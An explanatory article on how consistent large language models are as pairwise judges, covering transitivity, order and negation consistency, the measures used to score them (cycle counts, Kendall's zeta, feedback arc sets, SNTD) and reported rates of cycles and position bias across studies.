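# Training data that makes language models' preference judgements consistent

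## What does it mean for a model's preference judgements to be consistent?

Researchers and companies now routinely ask large language models which of two texts is better. A model's preference judgements are consistent to the extent that they don't contradict one another. A model contradicts itself if it prefers one summary to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, or if it changes its verdict when the same two summaries are presented in the opposite order. One line of research tries to make models more consistent by changing the comparisons they are trained on.

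### Judges and the questions they answer

A language model that makes preference judgements is called a judge. The term LLM-as-a-judge (LLM for large language model) comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023). They wanted a cheaper substitute for the people who rate chatbot answers, and found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

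In a pairwise comparison, a judge picks the better of two items. The prompt can be very simple. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gave the judge a source text and two summaries, labelled A and B, then asked: "Which summary candidate has better coherence?" The last line told the model to answer only with A or B. The same template works for a search engine if "summary" is replaced with "document" and "has better coherence" with "is more relevant to the query".

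A judge can instead score each text separately, say from 1 to 5. Zheng and colleagues expected such scores to drift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes comparisons as generally more stable and closer to human judgement. In *Aligning with Human Judgement*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) first tried adjusting a model's scores towards the overall spread of human scores. The average error fell from 1.62 to 1.16 on one dataset but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on another. They concluded that models and people apply different standards when scoring, and turned to pairwise comparisons because they believed the gap is smaller there.

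A model's verdicts have several uses. One is ranking AI systems. In the Arena-Hard benchmark, which *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes, a judge compares each chatbot's answers to 500 hard prompts with those of one fixed baseline model. Another use is reordering search results. In *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023) fetched 100 passages with an ordinary keyword search, then had a language model reorder them by comparing pairs. Major cloud platforms now sell reranking by language model as a core function, according to *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?* (Wisznia, Bolaños and colleagues, 2025). Verdicts can also become labels for training other models, which *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists under learning from AI feedback. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) reports growing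 interest in having judges rank people, to help decide which homeless household gets housing first or which patient in an emergency department is treated first.

### Training on preferences

Fine-tuning trains a working model further on a smaller set of examples. For a judge, each example is a comparison prompt with the right letter, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that letter a more probable output. *FairJudge* (2026) names JudgeLM, PandaLM and Prometheus among the models trained as dedicated judges. Preference labels are also used to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to score answers by training on people's comparisons, and the chatbot is then trained to produce answers that score highly.

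Preference labels are noisy. Liu and colleagues note that two people who annotate the same preference data typically agree on 60% to 80% of it, and a set of labels can contain the same contradictions that the model is meant to avoid. More labels cost money, so researchers often turn to data augmentation, which makes new training examples from existing ones. From the label "A beats B", a program can write the same question with the texts in the other order, or the question "which is worse?" with B as its answer. These additions are exactly as accurate as the original label. The program can also combine "A beats B" and "B beats C" to write "A beats C", but this is riskier because nobody compared A with C, and a mistake in either label spreads to the new one. REPAIR, the method in *Aligning with Logic*, also infers new comparisons, but as a precaution it first estimates one ranking from all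 the noisy comparisons and then writes new comparisons that agree with that ranking.

### The three properties

Transitivity concerns three or more items. Someone looking for a flat prefers the one by the park to the one by the station, and the one by the station to the one over the bakery. They should then prefer the park flat to the bakery flat. If they pick the bakery flat instead, no ranking of the three flats fits all three choices, and there is no best flat to rent.

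Commutativity, also called order consistency, means that a judge gives the same verdict on two items regardless of which it sees first. Model judges often fail this test. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 called one chatbot's answer more detailed and superior when it came first, then preferred the other chatbot's answer when the order was swapped. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that, across 1,120 pairs of answers, the two orders produced incompatible verdicts on 76.2% of pairs for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4% for Qwen-3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. All three are small or cheap models, so these figures are weak evidence about the strongest judges.

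Position bias, a judge's tendency to favour the first or second item regardless of content, often causes these failures, but a judge can be inconsistent without it. A judge that tossed a coin for every question would contradict itself on about half of all swapped pairs while favouring neither position. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, therefore report both how often the judge picks the same text after the swap and, when it does not, how often it picks whichever text came first.

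Negation consistency means that a judge asked which of two texts is better, and then which is worse, should choose a different text each time, provided the rest of the prompt stays the same. Liu and colleagues call this property negation invariance. If the judge chooses the same text both times, either the changed word did not affect the output properly or the verdict on that pair was already close to chance.

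None of the three properties guarantees another. For example, a judge might always pick the text it sees first. If it compares every pair in a list once, with the earlier text always shown first, its answers form a ranking without contradictions, which is the order of the list. But swapping the texts in each pair reverses every verdict, and the judge still picks the first text when asked which is worse.

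### Judgements as arrows

Contradictions among many items are easier to see in a preference graph, where each item is a point and each comparison is an arrow from the winner to the loser. The flat-hunter's first two choices give an arrow from park to station and another from station to bakery. A third arrow from bakery to park would complete a loop, called a cycle, but an arrow from park to bakery would not. If a graph has no cycles, its items can be put in a ranking, which is a row with every arrow pointing the same way.

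Three items allow eight different sets of pairwise preferences. Six of them match a ranking and two are cycles, so a judge that chooses at random avoids a cycle three times out of four. Finding no cycles in a handful of triples is therefore weak evidence that a judge is consistent.

When a judge has compared every pair, checking for loops of three is enough to find out whether there are any loops at all. Suppose A beat B, B beat C, C beat D and D beat A. The judge has also compared A with C. If A won, then A, C and D form a loop; if C won, then A, B and C do. This argument fails when some pairs are missing, and Liu and colleagues draw a graph with a loop of four and none of three. Missing pairs are common in preference data from human annotators.

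*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts it as a contradiction when A ties with B and B ties with C but A and C do not tie. Brocai and Becker answer that such judgements can be sound, and they seem right where the ties come from small differences. For example, a person who cannot taste one extra grain of sugar can still taste a hundred. The dispute matters because researchers often record a tie when a verdict flips after the two options swap places, so failures of commutativity also show up as failures of transitivity. In Brocai and Becker's data, the two failure rates have a correlation of 0.928.

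### Consistency and accuracy

A judge that always prefers the longer text has all three properties. If the first text is longer than the second and the second is longer than the third, the first is longer than the third. Swapping two texts does not change their lengths, and the judge will pick the shorter text when asked which is worse. But a judge like this is often wrong. Zheng and colleagues took 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list and padded each with a rephrased copy of the list, which added words but no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time. The example is now mostly an illustration. Among the fifteen judges in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), cheap models had a strong bias towards longer texts and frontier models had none.

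Pokharel and colleagues give a more extreme case, a program that shuffles the candidates at random and then answers every question according to that order. It never contradicts itself within a run, but its next run produces an unrelated ranking. They add that their measures cannot detect a judge with a perfectly consistent bias.

A contradiction proves that a judge made a mistake, even without a human label. If one flat really is better than the other, a judge that has chosen each of them once must have been wrong once. But a judge that never contradicts itself can still be wrong. Psychologists make the same distinction between reliability, whether a measurement repeats, and validity, whether it measures the right thing. Zheng and colleagues found that three worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's agreement with itself after a swap from 65.0% to 77.5%, but they left the examples out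 of their standard prompt, partly because of cost and partly because "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

A model can also judge inconsistently and still rank items about as accurately as a more consistent model. Brocai and Becker had language models rank 200 school texts by how easy they are to understand, and compared the rankings with teachers' choices. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs when the order of the two texts was swapped. Its ranking correlated 0.676 with the teachers' (1 would mean the same order), close to the 0.691 of GPT-5.4-nano, which kept 78% of its verdicts. Gemma's verdict changed on 91% of the pairs in the quarter that the teachers rated closest together, and on 54% in the quarter they rated furthest apart. Brocai and Becker argue that the verdicts that held on the distant pairs were enough to recover the ranking, because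 mistakes between similarly rated texts barely change the final order and tend to cancel out over many comparisons. Errors cancel out less when a procedure makes fewer comparisons.

### What a contradiction costs

Most practical procedures compare only some of the pairs. A hundred documents make 4,950 pairs, or 9,900 prompts if the judge compares each pair in both orders. Merge sort, a standard sorting algorithm, needs only about 660 comparisons, but Liu and colleagues point out that this reduction depends on a transitive judge. The algorithm builds short sorted lists and merges them by comparing the items at the front. It places the winner ahead of everything left in the other list, without having the judge compare it with the items further back.

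When the judge's preferences form a cycle, the final ranking can depend on the order in which the items arrive. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the program sorts the first two items it receives and then merges in the third. If the items arrive as A, B, C, then A beats B, C beats A, and the output is C, A, B. The program never compares B with C, so it ranks C above B even though the judge prefers B. If they arrive as B, C, A, the output is A, B, C, and if they arrive as C, A, B, it is B, C, A. The judge's preferences are the same in all three cases, but a different item comes first each time.

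Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-RankFusion*, measured this dependence in document search. They sorted 100 passages for each of 43 queries and scored the top ten results on a scale to 100 that gives more weight to higher places. With GPT-4 as judge and bubble sort, which moves a passage up by comparing it with its neighbour, the score was 72.04 from the usual starting order and 39.56 from a deliberately hard one. With heapsort, another sorting algorithm, the score fell only from 73.48 to 72.71. The hard order was a worst case for bubble sort, built by reversing the ranking from the judge's own full set of comparisons, so the drop is better read as an upper limit than as a prediction. Cycles don't explain all of the drop, because a verdict that flipped when the two passages were shown in the opposite order counted as a tie, and most of the inconsistent triples found for GPT-4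 involved ties.

It is unclear how much intransitivity worsens rankings in ordinary use. Qin and colleagues got good rankings with heapsort, though they knew the comparisons might not be transitive. Wisznia and colleagues leave measuring the loss to future work. *BlitzRank* (2026) treats the items in a cycle as tied instead of forcing an order on them. Ties may be good enough for documents, but they are harder to accept when the items are people and there is only one bed. Pokharel and colleagues object that it is unfair for a person's rank to depend on how an algorithm happened to resolve the judge's contradictions.

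Training a judge to avoid such contradictions raises three questions: how to measure them, which training comparisons reduce them, and how to tell whether the judge has really improved. The third question matters because a judge that only counts words would get a perfect consistency score.

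## How is consistency measured?

Every measure of consistency counts something in a table of verdicts. Researchers have counted loops, the items in loops, and the verdicts they would have to discard to remove the loops. These counts can differ greatly on the same data. In the four-item example below, five of the six verdicts fit a single ranking, yet the judge gets the lowest possible score on one standard scale.

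### A score for each property

Liu and colleagues define s_tran(K) for transitivity, s_comm for commutativity and s_neg for negation consistency. Each score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means no contradictions were found. All three use a set of N items, x_1 to x_N, such as the 16 summaries of one source text in the SummEval dataset. F(x_i, x_j) is the item the judge picks, not the letter it prints, when the prompt shows x_i first and x_j second.

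To calculate s_tran(K), a program builds the preference graph. It shows the judge each pair, lower-numbered item first, and draws an arrow from x_i to x_j if the judge gives x_i a probability of at least one half. Otherwise the arrow runs from x_j to x_i. The program then picks K of the N items at random, keeps only the arrows between them and looks for a cycle. It follows the arrows from one item and lists the items on its path. An arrow that leads back to an item on the path completes a cycle. When the program reaches a dead end, it steps back and tries another arrow, and it continues until it has visited every item.

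The program draws M such sets, and the score is the share of them without a cycle:

s_tran(K) = (1/M) × Σ 1_acyclic(S_i), summed over i = 1 to M

S_i is the i-th set of K items with its arrows, and 1_acyclic(S_i) equals 1 if the set has no cycle and 0 otherwise. K can be any number from 3 to N.

Sampling saves time because the number of possible sets grows quickly with set size. Sixteen summaries contain 560 sets of three but 4,368 sets of five. Liu and colleagues cap M, the number of sets sampled, at 1,000. A sample of that size has a margin of error of at most about 3 percentage points at 95% confidence, reached when the true share is one half. That margin covers only the error from sampling sets, and a different collection of texts or a second run of the judge could move the score by more. Liu and colleagues score each source text separately and report the average.

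Four items are few enough to score by hand. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, A to D, B to C, B to D, C to A, and D to C. There are four sets of three:

- A, B, C: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which is a cycle.
- A, C, D: A beats D, D beats C and C beats A, which is also a cycle.
- A, B, D: A beats both of the others and B beats D, so there is no cycle.
- B, C, D: B beats both of the others and D beats C, so there is no cycle.

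Half of the sets of three are free of cycles, so s_tran(3) is 0.5. The only set of four contains a cycle, so s_tran(4) is 0.

These six verdicts reveal nothing about commutativity, because the judge has seen each pair in one order only. For s_comm, the program asks about every pair again with the items swapped:

s_comm = 2/(N(N − 1)) × Σ 1[F(x_i, x_j) = F(x_j, x_i)], summed over all pairs with i < j

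The bracket equals 1 if the same item wins in both orders and 0 otherwise. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the fraction in front turns the sum into an average.

For s_neg, the program keeps the two items where they are and asks which is worse. If G(x_i, x_j) is the item that the judge picks as worse, the score is:

s_neg = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σ 1[G(x_i, x_j) ≠ F(x_i, x_j)], summed over all i and j with i ≠ j

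Liu and colleagues write the condition with a negation sign, but for two items this is equivalent. The sum includes each pair in both orders, so every pair requires two questions in each order, or four prompts. For 16 summaries, that is 480 prompts per source text, or 48,000 for all 100 source texts in SummEval.

The same formulas work when the answers are not A and B. In one task from *Aligning with Logic*, the judge answers yes or no to whether one event in a story happens later than another. A judge that always says yes would score 0 on s_comm, because its answers imply that each event happens later than the other. It would also score 0 on s_neg, because its answers imply that the first event is both later and earlier than the second.

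### What a coin would score

These scores mean little without knowing what a judge with no preferences at all would get. K items form K(K − 1)/2 pairs. If a coin decides each pair, every one of the 2^(K(K − 1)/2) possible sets of arrows is equally likely. A complete set of arrows has no cycle exactly when it matches a ranking, and K items can be ranked in K! ways (K! is K × (K − 1) × … × 1). A coin therefore avoids a cycle with probability

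K! / 2^(K(K − 1)/2)

which is 75% for three items, 37.5% for four, 11.7% for five and 2.2% for six. An s_tran(3) of 0.80 is barely better than chance, while an s_tran(5) of 0.80 is far above it.

Liu and colleagues give the number of possible sets of arrows as 2^K, a misprint for 2^(K(K − 1)/2). Both formulas give 8 for three items, but for four items 2^K gives only 16, too few to represent the 24 different rankings.

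The coin-flip levels apply only when the judge has compared every pair, because loops are rarer when arrows are missing. Five items joined in a chain by four arrows can't form a loop, whichever way the arrows point, so coin flips would score 100%.

A judge that guesses by coin flip scores 50% on s_comm and s_neg, but a biased judge can score lower. If a judge ignores the texts and picks the first one with probability p, it chooses the same text in both orders with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50% when p is 0.5, 32% when p is 0.8, and 0 when the judge always picks the first text. An s_comm well below 50% is therefore a sign of position bias, not noise. A low s_neg is harder to interpret, because the judge may have a position bias or may be overlooking the word "worse".

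Other measures have different chance levels. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, had models compare the four answer options of exam questions two at a time. Random answers scored 59.4 out of 100 on their transitivity measure, which depends on following chains of verdicts, but would score 37.5 on s_tran(4) on the same scale. They also asked for complete rankings, once with the best option first and once with the worst first. GPT-4o's two rankings were exact mirror images for 44.6% of the questions. This is far above chance, because two random rankings of four options would mirror each other only one time in 24, or about 4%, whereas a coin gets 50% on s_neg.

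### Counting triples, arrows and items

Statisticians were measuring the consistency of human judges long before there were language models. Kendall and Babington Smith counted circular triads, which are sets of three items that form a cycle. Pokharel and colleagues apply their method to language models. If the judge has compared every pair among n items, and item i has won w_i of its comparisons, the number of circular triads is

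T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w_i(w_i − 1)/2

The first term is the number of triples. In every triple without a cycle, exactly one item beats the other two, so the program can count those triples by counting the pairs of items that each item has beaten. The remaining triples are cycles. In the four-item example, A and B have two wins each and C and D have one, so T = 4 − (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 2, which matches the list above. The program can compute T from the number of wins for each item, without checking individual triples.

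Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency, ζ (zeta), is 1 − T/T_max, where T is the number of circular triads and T_max is the largest number that n items can have. T_max is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. The coefficient ranges from 0, the worst possible, to 1. For four items T_max is 2, so ζ is 0 in the example.

When the program checks every triple, the share that forms a cycle is 1 − s_tran(3). But ζ uses more of its scale. Among 16 items, at most 168 of the 560 triples can be circular, so s_tran(3) can't fall below 0.70. For very long lists, this minimum approaches 0.75, which is also the average score for choices made by coin flip. ζ can still reach 0 in these cases, and its average for coin-flip choices falls as the list grows, from 0.5 for four items to 0.17 for 16 and 0.09 for 30.

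This also means that ζ changes with list length even if the judge doesn't change. If 5% of triples are circular, ζ is 0.85 for ten items and approaches 0.80 for very long lists. Comparing lists of different lengths therefore requires converting ζ back to the share of circular triples.

The share of triples that form cycles is easy to estimate from incomplete data. Pokharel and colleagues had models compare a random 40% of the pairs in their lists of homeless households, and checked a triple for a cycle only if the model had compared all three of its pairs. Only 6.4% of triples (0.4 cubed) meet that condition, but a list of 325 single adults still yields about 360,000 of them. Because the pairs were chosen at random, the estimate has no systematic error. The share of cycles also stayed roughly constant as they added more households, so a trial on 30 cases can give a fair idea of how often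 a judge will produce cycles on several hundred.

Another approach is to find the ranking that agrees with the most verdicts and count the arrows that disagree with it. Graph theorists call these arrows a minimum feedback arc set, because removing them leaves no cycle. In the example, removing the arrow from C to A leaves the ranking A, B, D, C. Although this is only one arrow in six, it is the most that any set of verdicts on four items can require. The share can't exceed one half for any number of items, because if a ranking disagrees with more than half of the arrows, its reverse disagrees with fewer than half.

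In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) apply this count to models that choose between baby names, numbers or fictional cities. They approximate the count, because an exact search would take too long on graphs with about 200 items, and compare the result with those for 50 graphs whose arrows point in random directions. They draw an arrow for each order in which the judge sees a pair. If swapping the order changes the verdict, the two arrows contradict each other and one must be removed, so the count includes failures of commutativity as well as transitivity.

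*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts items instead of arrows. It finds groups in which every item can be reached from every other by following the arrows, known as strongly connected components, and reports the share of all items that are in a group of three or more. In the example, arrows run from A to B, B to D, D to C and C back to A, so all four items are in one group and the score is 100%. *ELSPR* draws its arrows towards the winner, but this doesn't affect the score, because a loop is still a loop when all its arrows are reversed.

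A single verdict can move this score from 0 to 100%. Suppose a judge compares seven answers and its verdicts all fit one ranking, except that it prefers the last answer to the first. The other verdicts lead from the first answer down to the last, and this one leads back to the first, so all seven are in one group. The table compares this case with the four-item example. The last column gives the average over the 64 possible sets of verdicts on four items, which is the expected score if each verdict is decided by a coin flip.

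| Measure | No contradictions | Four-item example | Seven items, last beats first | Coin flips on four items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s_tran(3) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| s_tran(4) | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| ζ | 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Arrows to remove | 0 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 21 | 0.63 of 6 |
| Items in cyclic groups | 0% | 100% | 100% | 56% |

The scores depend as much on which answers the judge puts in the wrong order as on how many mistakes it makes. If the judge had wrongly reversed the first and second answers instead, its verdicts would form a different ranking with no cycles, and it would get a perfect score on every measure in the table.

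Yu and colleagues also report structural entropy, which measures how clearly the verdicts separate the items. It is 0 for a plain ranking. When all n items are in one group, the formula reduces to

−Σ (w_i/W) log(w_i/W) / log n

where w_i is the number of wins of item i, with a tie counting as a win for both sides, and W is the total. The four-item example scores 0.96, close to the maximum of 1 that four tied items would get. Ties show where entropy and the share of items part ways. Yu and colleagues leave a group out of the share if all its items tie with each other, because such ties don't contradict one another, but the entropy is high because the judge has not separated the items.

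### Ties and degrees of preference

If ties are allowed, the three comparisons between items A, B and C have 27 possible outcomes instead of 8. Thirteen of them fit a ranking in which items can share a place. The 14 inconsistent outcomes include the two cycles and cases such as A beating B and B beating C while A only ties with C.

Wang and colleagues count all 14 as contradictions. Their non-transitivity ratio, NTR_k, is the share of sets of k items that contain at least one such triple. Without ties, it would equal 1 − s_tran(k). Their baseline method records a tie when the verdict flips after the two items are swapped. A judge that tosses a coin every time would therefore tie on half of all pairs, and only 13 of every 32 triples (41%) would be free of contradictions, compared with 75% without ties. A high NTR may therefore reflect position bias or close calls more than cycles.

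In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) have three chatbots answer the same instructions and report the percentage of instructions on which the judge's preferences are non-transitive (PNT). They average the judge's probabilities over both orders and count a result between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. Their rules are meant to catch the same 14 outcomes, but two entries in the printed list are transitive because they mistakenly have B beating C instead of tying with it.

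The width of the tie band can change which judge looks more consistent. On three chatbots of similar strength, Xu and colleagues found a PNT of 8.45% for GPT-4-Turbo and 20.87% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Without the tie band, the figures fell to 2.86% and 1.99%, so the weaker judge looked more consistent. GPT-3.5-Turbo mostly chose by position, so averaging the two orders left its probabilities close to 50%, and these comparisons counted as ties under the band. Xu and colleagues suggest that without the band, small fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, decided these close comparisons transitively.

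PNT also doesn't measure how severe a violation is. If a judge is certain that A beats B and that B beats C, the instruction counts as non-transitive whether the judge gives A a 0% or a 49% chance of beating C. Xu and colleagues therefore add the soft non-transitivity deviation (SNTD), which uses the judge's probabilities. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. The model gives each text a quality score γ and sets the probability that A beats B to 1/(1 + e^−(γ_A − γ_B)).

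Under this model, any two of the three comparisons predict the third. For example, if the judge gives A an 80% chance against C, the odds are 4 to 1. If it gives B a 60% chance against C, they are 1.5 to 1. A should then beat B at odds of 4/1.5, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 73%. SNTD compares each of the three observed probabilities with the one predicted from the other two. It measures each gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions that is 0 when they are identical, and averages the three results. The prediction formula in the paper lacks a minus sign in the exponent, so as printed it gives 27% instead of 73%.

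SNTD can separate cases that PNT can't. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, two sets of chatbots had the same PNT of 3.98%, but SNTD was 0.1121 for the set with large gaps in quality and 0.1215 for the set in which two chatbots were close in quality. But a judge with perfectly transitive preferences can still have a positive SNTD. For example, a judge might prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, each with 90% probability. These preferences are transitive, but the Bradley–Terry model predicts 99% for A against C from the first two. Some of the deviation then comes from the Bradley–Terry model's poor fit to the judge rather than from intransitivity.

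### How large should K be?

When the judge has compared every pair, K = 3 is enough to detect any loop. A larger K makes the test stricter, because a set fails if even one triple in it forms a loop. Liu and colleagues found that as K grows, scores fall and the gaps between models widen, but models rarely do well at K = 3 and badly at K = 5. They report s_tran(5) and say that the best K depends on the models and the task. Wang and colleagues report sets of four and five because their models' scores on triples were too similar. A larger K needs no extra prompts, only more computation on the same verdicts.

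A larger K also reflects how the contradictions are spread. Suppose that among six items, A, B and C form a cycle, D, E and F form another, and everything in the first trio beats everything in the second. Two of the 20 triples are circular, so s_tran(3) is 0.9. A perfect ranking of six items, changed only so that the fourth beats the first, also has two circular triples and the same s_tran(3). But s_tran(5) is 0 for the two cycles, since any five of the items include a complete trio, and 0.33 for the altered ranking.

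When pairs are missing, K = 3 is no longer enough, because a loop of four may contain no loop of three, and detecting it requires a K of at least four.

### Which measure for which purpose?

s_tran with a fixed K is a sensible way to compare a judge before and after training, as long as both versions compare the same pairs in the same order. s_comm and s_neg are best reported separately. A measure that counts a verdict as a tie when it changes with the order of the answers mixes position bias with intransitivity, so training that fixed only the position bias would seem to fix both.

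If the list is too long for a judge to compare every pair, the share of circular triples is the most practical measure, because it can be estimated from a random sample of pairs. The number of arrows to remove is more useful for producing a ranking, because it comes with a ranking and a list of the verdicts that disagree with it. The share of items in cyclic groups is good for finding items that need a second look, but it is a poor way to grade a judge, because one verdict in 21 can push it to the maximum. SNTD suits close calls, where a yes-or-no verdict loses most of the information, but it needs the judge's probabilities.

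None of these measures shows whether a judge would give the same answer if asked again. Liu and colleagues check this by having a model reason through the same question ten times, with some randomness in its output, and recording the share of answers that match the majority. The lowest possible score is 50%, but a judge choosing at random between two options would average about 62%. For whole rankings, Pokharel and colleagues use Kendall's τ (tau), which takes the number of pairs of items that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

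The choice between ζ and τ changed which model looked best. Pokharel and colleagues tested small versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek on three sets of housing cases and one set of emergency patients. On all four sets, Llama had the highest ζ and Qwen had the highest τ. Qwen also had the lowest ζ on three of the four.

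## How inconsistent are language models, and why?

In experiments from 2026, language models' verdicts formed cycles in roughly 1% to 6% of triples. Judges differ much more in how the order of the texts affects them. Swapping two texts changed few of one judge's verdicts and most of another's. These experiments mainly used small or older models, but the newest study found a different kind of contradiction in recent flagship models.

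### Prices that don't add up

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether models put consistent dollar values on flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The researchers gave each model a short description of a person's preferences, then asked two kinds of question. One asked for the most the person would pay for an item, and the other asked how much the price of a second offer would have to change for the person to like both offers equally.

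The answers to the two questions should match. Suppose a model values one flight at $300 and another at $350, and the airline charges $220 for the first and $300 for the second. The traveller gains $80 from the first flight and $50 from the second. If asked to compare the two offers directly, the model should answer that the second flight would have to be $30 cheaper to be as good a deal as the first.

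Ford and colleagues asked each of the six models 300 questions, 15 times each, and compared the averages. The two methods differed by more than chance would explain in 85% of 48 comparisons for Claude Opus 4.8, 83% for GPT-5.5 and 42% for Qwen 3.6 27B. Few of these gaps would change a decision. The two methods clearly favoured opposite offers in six of the 48 comparisons for Claude Opus 4.8 and in one for GPT-5.5.

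A second test is closer to a test of transitivity. Ford and colleagues asked for the price difference between two offers directly, then added up the differences along a path through a third offer. The direct and summed differences disagreed by more than chance in 69% of 96 comparisons for Claude Opus 4.8 and in only 6% for Qwen. Qwen's lower figure doesn't make it the more consistent model, because a significance test can miss large gaps if a model's answers vary a lot. When the researchers looked for the set of hotel values that best fitted all of a model's answers, the typical error was 45% of the price for Qwen and 20% for Claude Opus 4.8. Going through a third offer rarely changed which offer came out ahead, with at most four clear reversals for any model.

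### Cycles in triage, summaries and long answers

Pokharel and colleagues measured cycles on a much larger scale, with three small models ranking homeless households and emergency patients. Their longest list had 698 families, and a 40% sample of its pairs contains about 97,000 comparisons. They report ζ, which converts to the share of triples that form a cycle. It was 1.8% to 3.4% for Llama-3-8B, depending on the list, and 3.7% to 4.6% for a DeepSeek model of the same size. Qwen2.5-7B reached 5.2% on the families.

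Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, used mostly larger models as judges. The four judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 articles on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance, and answered every question three times. On coherence, cycles made up 0.8% of triples for Llama-3.1-70B, 1.4% for GPT-4o-mini, 2.2% for Qwen-2.5-72B and 4.1% for Mistral-Small-3.1.

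They put more weight on the share of articles with at least one cycle, which ranged from 33% to 67% depending on the judge and the criterion. They argue that the low averages hide this. The contrast arises partly because eight summaries make 56 triples, so each article has 56 chances of a cycle. If cycles fell at random on 0.8% of triples, 36% of articles would have at least one, which is close to the 33% found for Llama.

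Mistral fits their argument better. If its cycles, which made up 4.1% of triples, had been scattered at random, about 90% of articles would have had at least one. Only half did, so the cycles were concentrated. In the worst article, 17 of the 56 triples were cycles, slightly more than the 14 expected from coin flips. Some clustering is unavoidable, though, because reversing one verdict between the best and the worst of eight summaries creates six cycles.

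*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers to questions, reports higher rates of transitivity violations, at 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash. But it tests a triple only if the first two verdicts form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. It leaves out triples in which B wins or loses both comparisons, because these cannot form a cycle. Random verdicts would therefore produce a 50% violation rate on this measure, compared with 25% if all triples were counted.

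These rates can also be converted to shares of all triples. If a triple has no cycle and its labels are arbitrary, B is the middle item one time in three, so a violation rate of v among the triples tested corresponds to a share of v/(3 − 2v). This gives 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% for the three models. After this conversion, the three studies' results look much more alike.

| Study | Judges | Task | Comparisons | Triples that form a cycle |
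|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokharel and colleagues | Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters | Housing and emergency triage | About 21,000 to 97,000 per run | 1.8–5.2% (converted) |
| Gupta and Kumar | Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B, Mistral-Small-3.1, GPT-4o-mini | Summaries, four criteria | 10,080 per judge, including repeats | 0.8–4.1% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama-4-Scout, Gemini-2.5-flash | Long answers | Three calls per pair | 1.6–5.7% (converted) |

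### Order effects differ more

In *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng et al., 2026), three inexpensive models compared pairs of summaries in both orders at temperature zero. Swapping the order changed the verdict on 908 pairs for Claude-Haiku-4.5, 329 for GPT-4o-mini and 142 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If each model judged the same 1,000 pairs as in the main experiment, these are 91%, 33% and 14%.

Most of the changes went in one direction. Claude-Haiku-4.5 chose whichever summary came second on 794 of its 908 pairs, and whichever came first on only one. Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates the quality of the summaries from the judge's preference for a position. For two equally good summaries, their estimates imply odds in favour of the second of about 110 to 1 for Claude-Haiku-4.5, 3 to 1 for GPT-4o-mini and 5 to 4 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the last of which is compatible with no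 bias.

A common shortcut is to check whether a judge's accuracy changes when the texts swap places. Jahan and colleagues found that accuracy rose by 0.5 percentage points for GPT-4o and fell by 1.7 for Llama-4-Scout and 2.0 for Gemini-2.5-flash. Many verdicts could still have changed, because those that went from right to wrong would offset those that went from wrong to right.

### Close calls

Judges contradict themselves more often when the items are similar. Xu and colleagues tested this with AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions for chatbots. They formed four trios of chatbots and had GPT-4-Turbo compare each pair of answers in both orders, twice per order. Its verdicts were non-transitive on 3.98% of instructions when all three chatbots were clearly separated in quality, and on 8.45% when all three were close. For the two trios with one large gap and one small gap, the rates were 3.98%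 and 5.96%.

The rise from 32 to 68 instructions is too large to put down to chance, but the tie band may account for some of it, since similar answers produce more ties. SNTD, which has no tie band, rose less steeply, from 0.1121 to 0.1431. The comparison also used only one trio of each type, so something else about those particular chatbots could have contributed to the rise.

GPT-3.5-Turbo showed no such pattern. Its verdicts were non-transitive on 21% to 23% of instructions in all four trios. Xu and colleagues suspect that it couldn't distinguish the answers well. If so, nearly every comparison was hard for it to decide, even when one chatbot was much better than the other.

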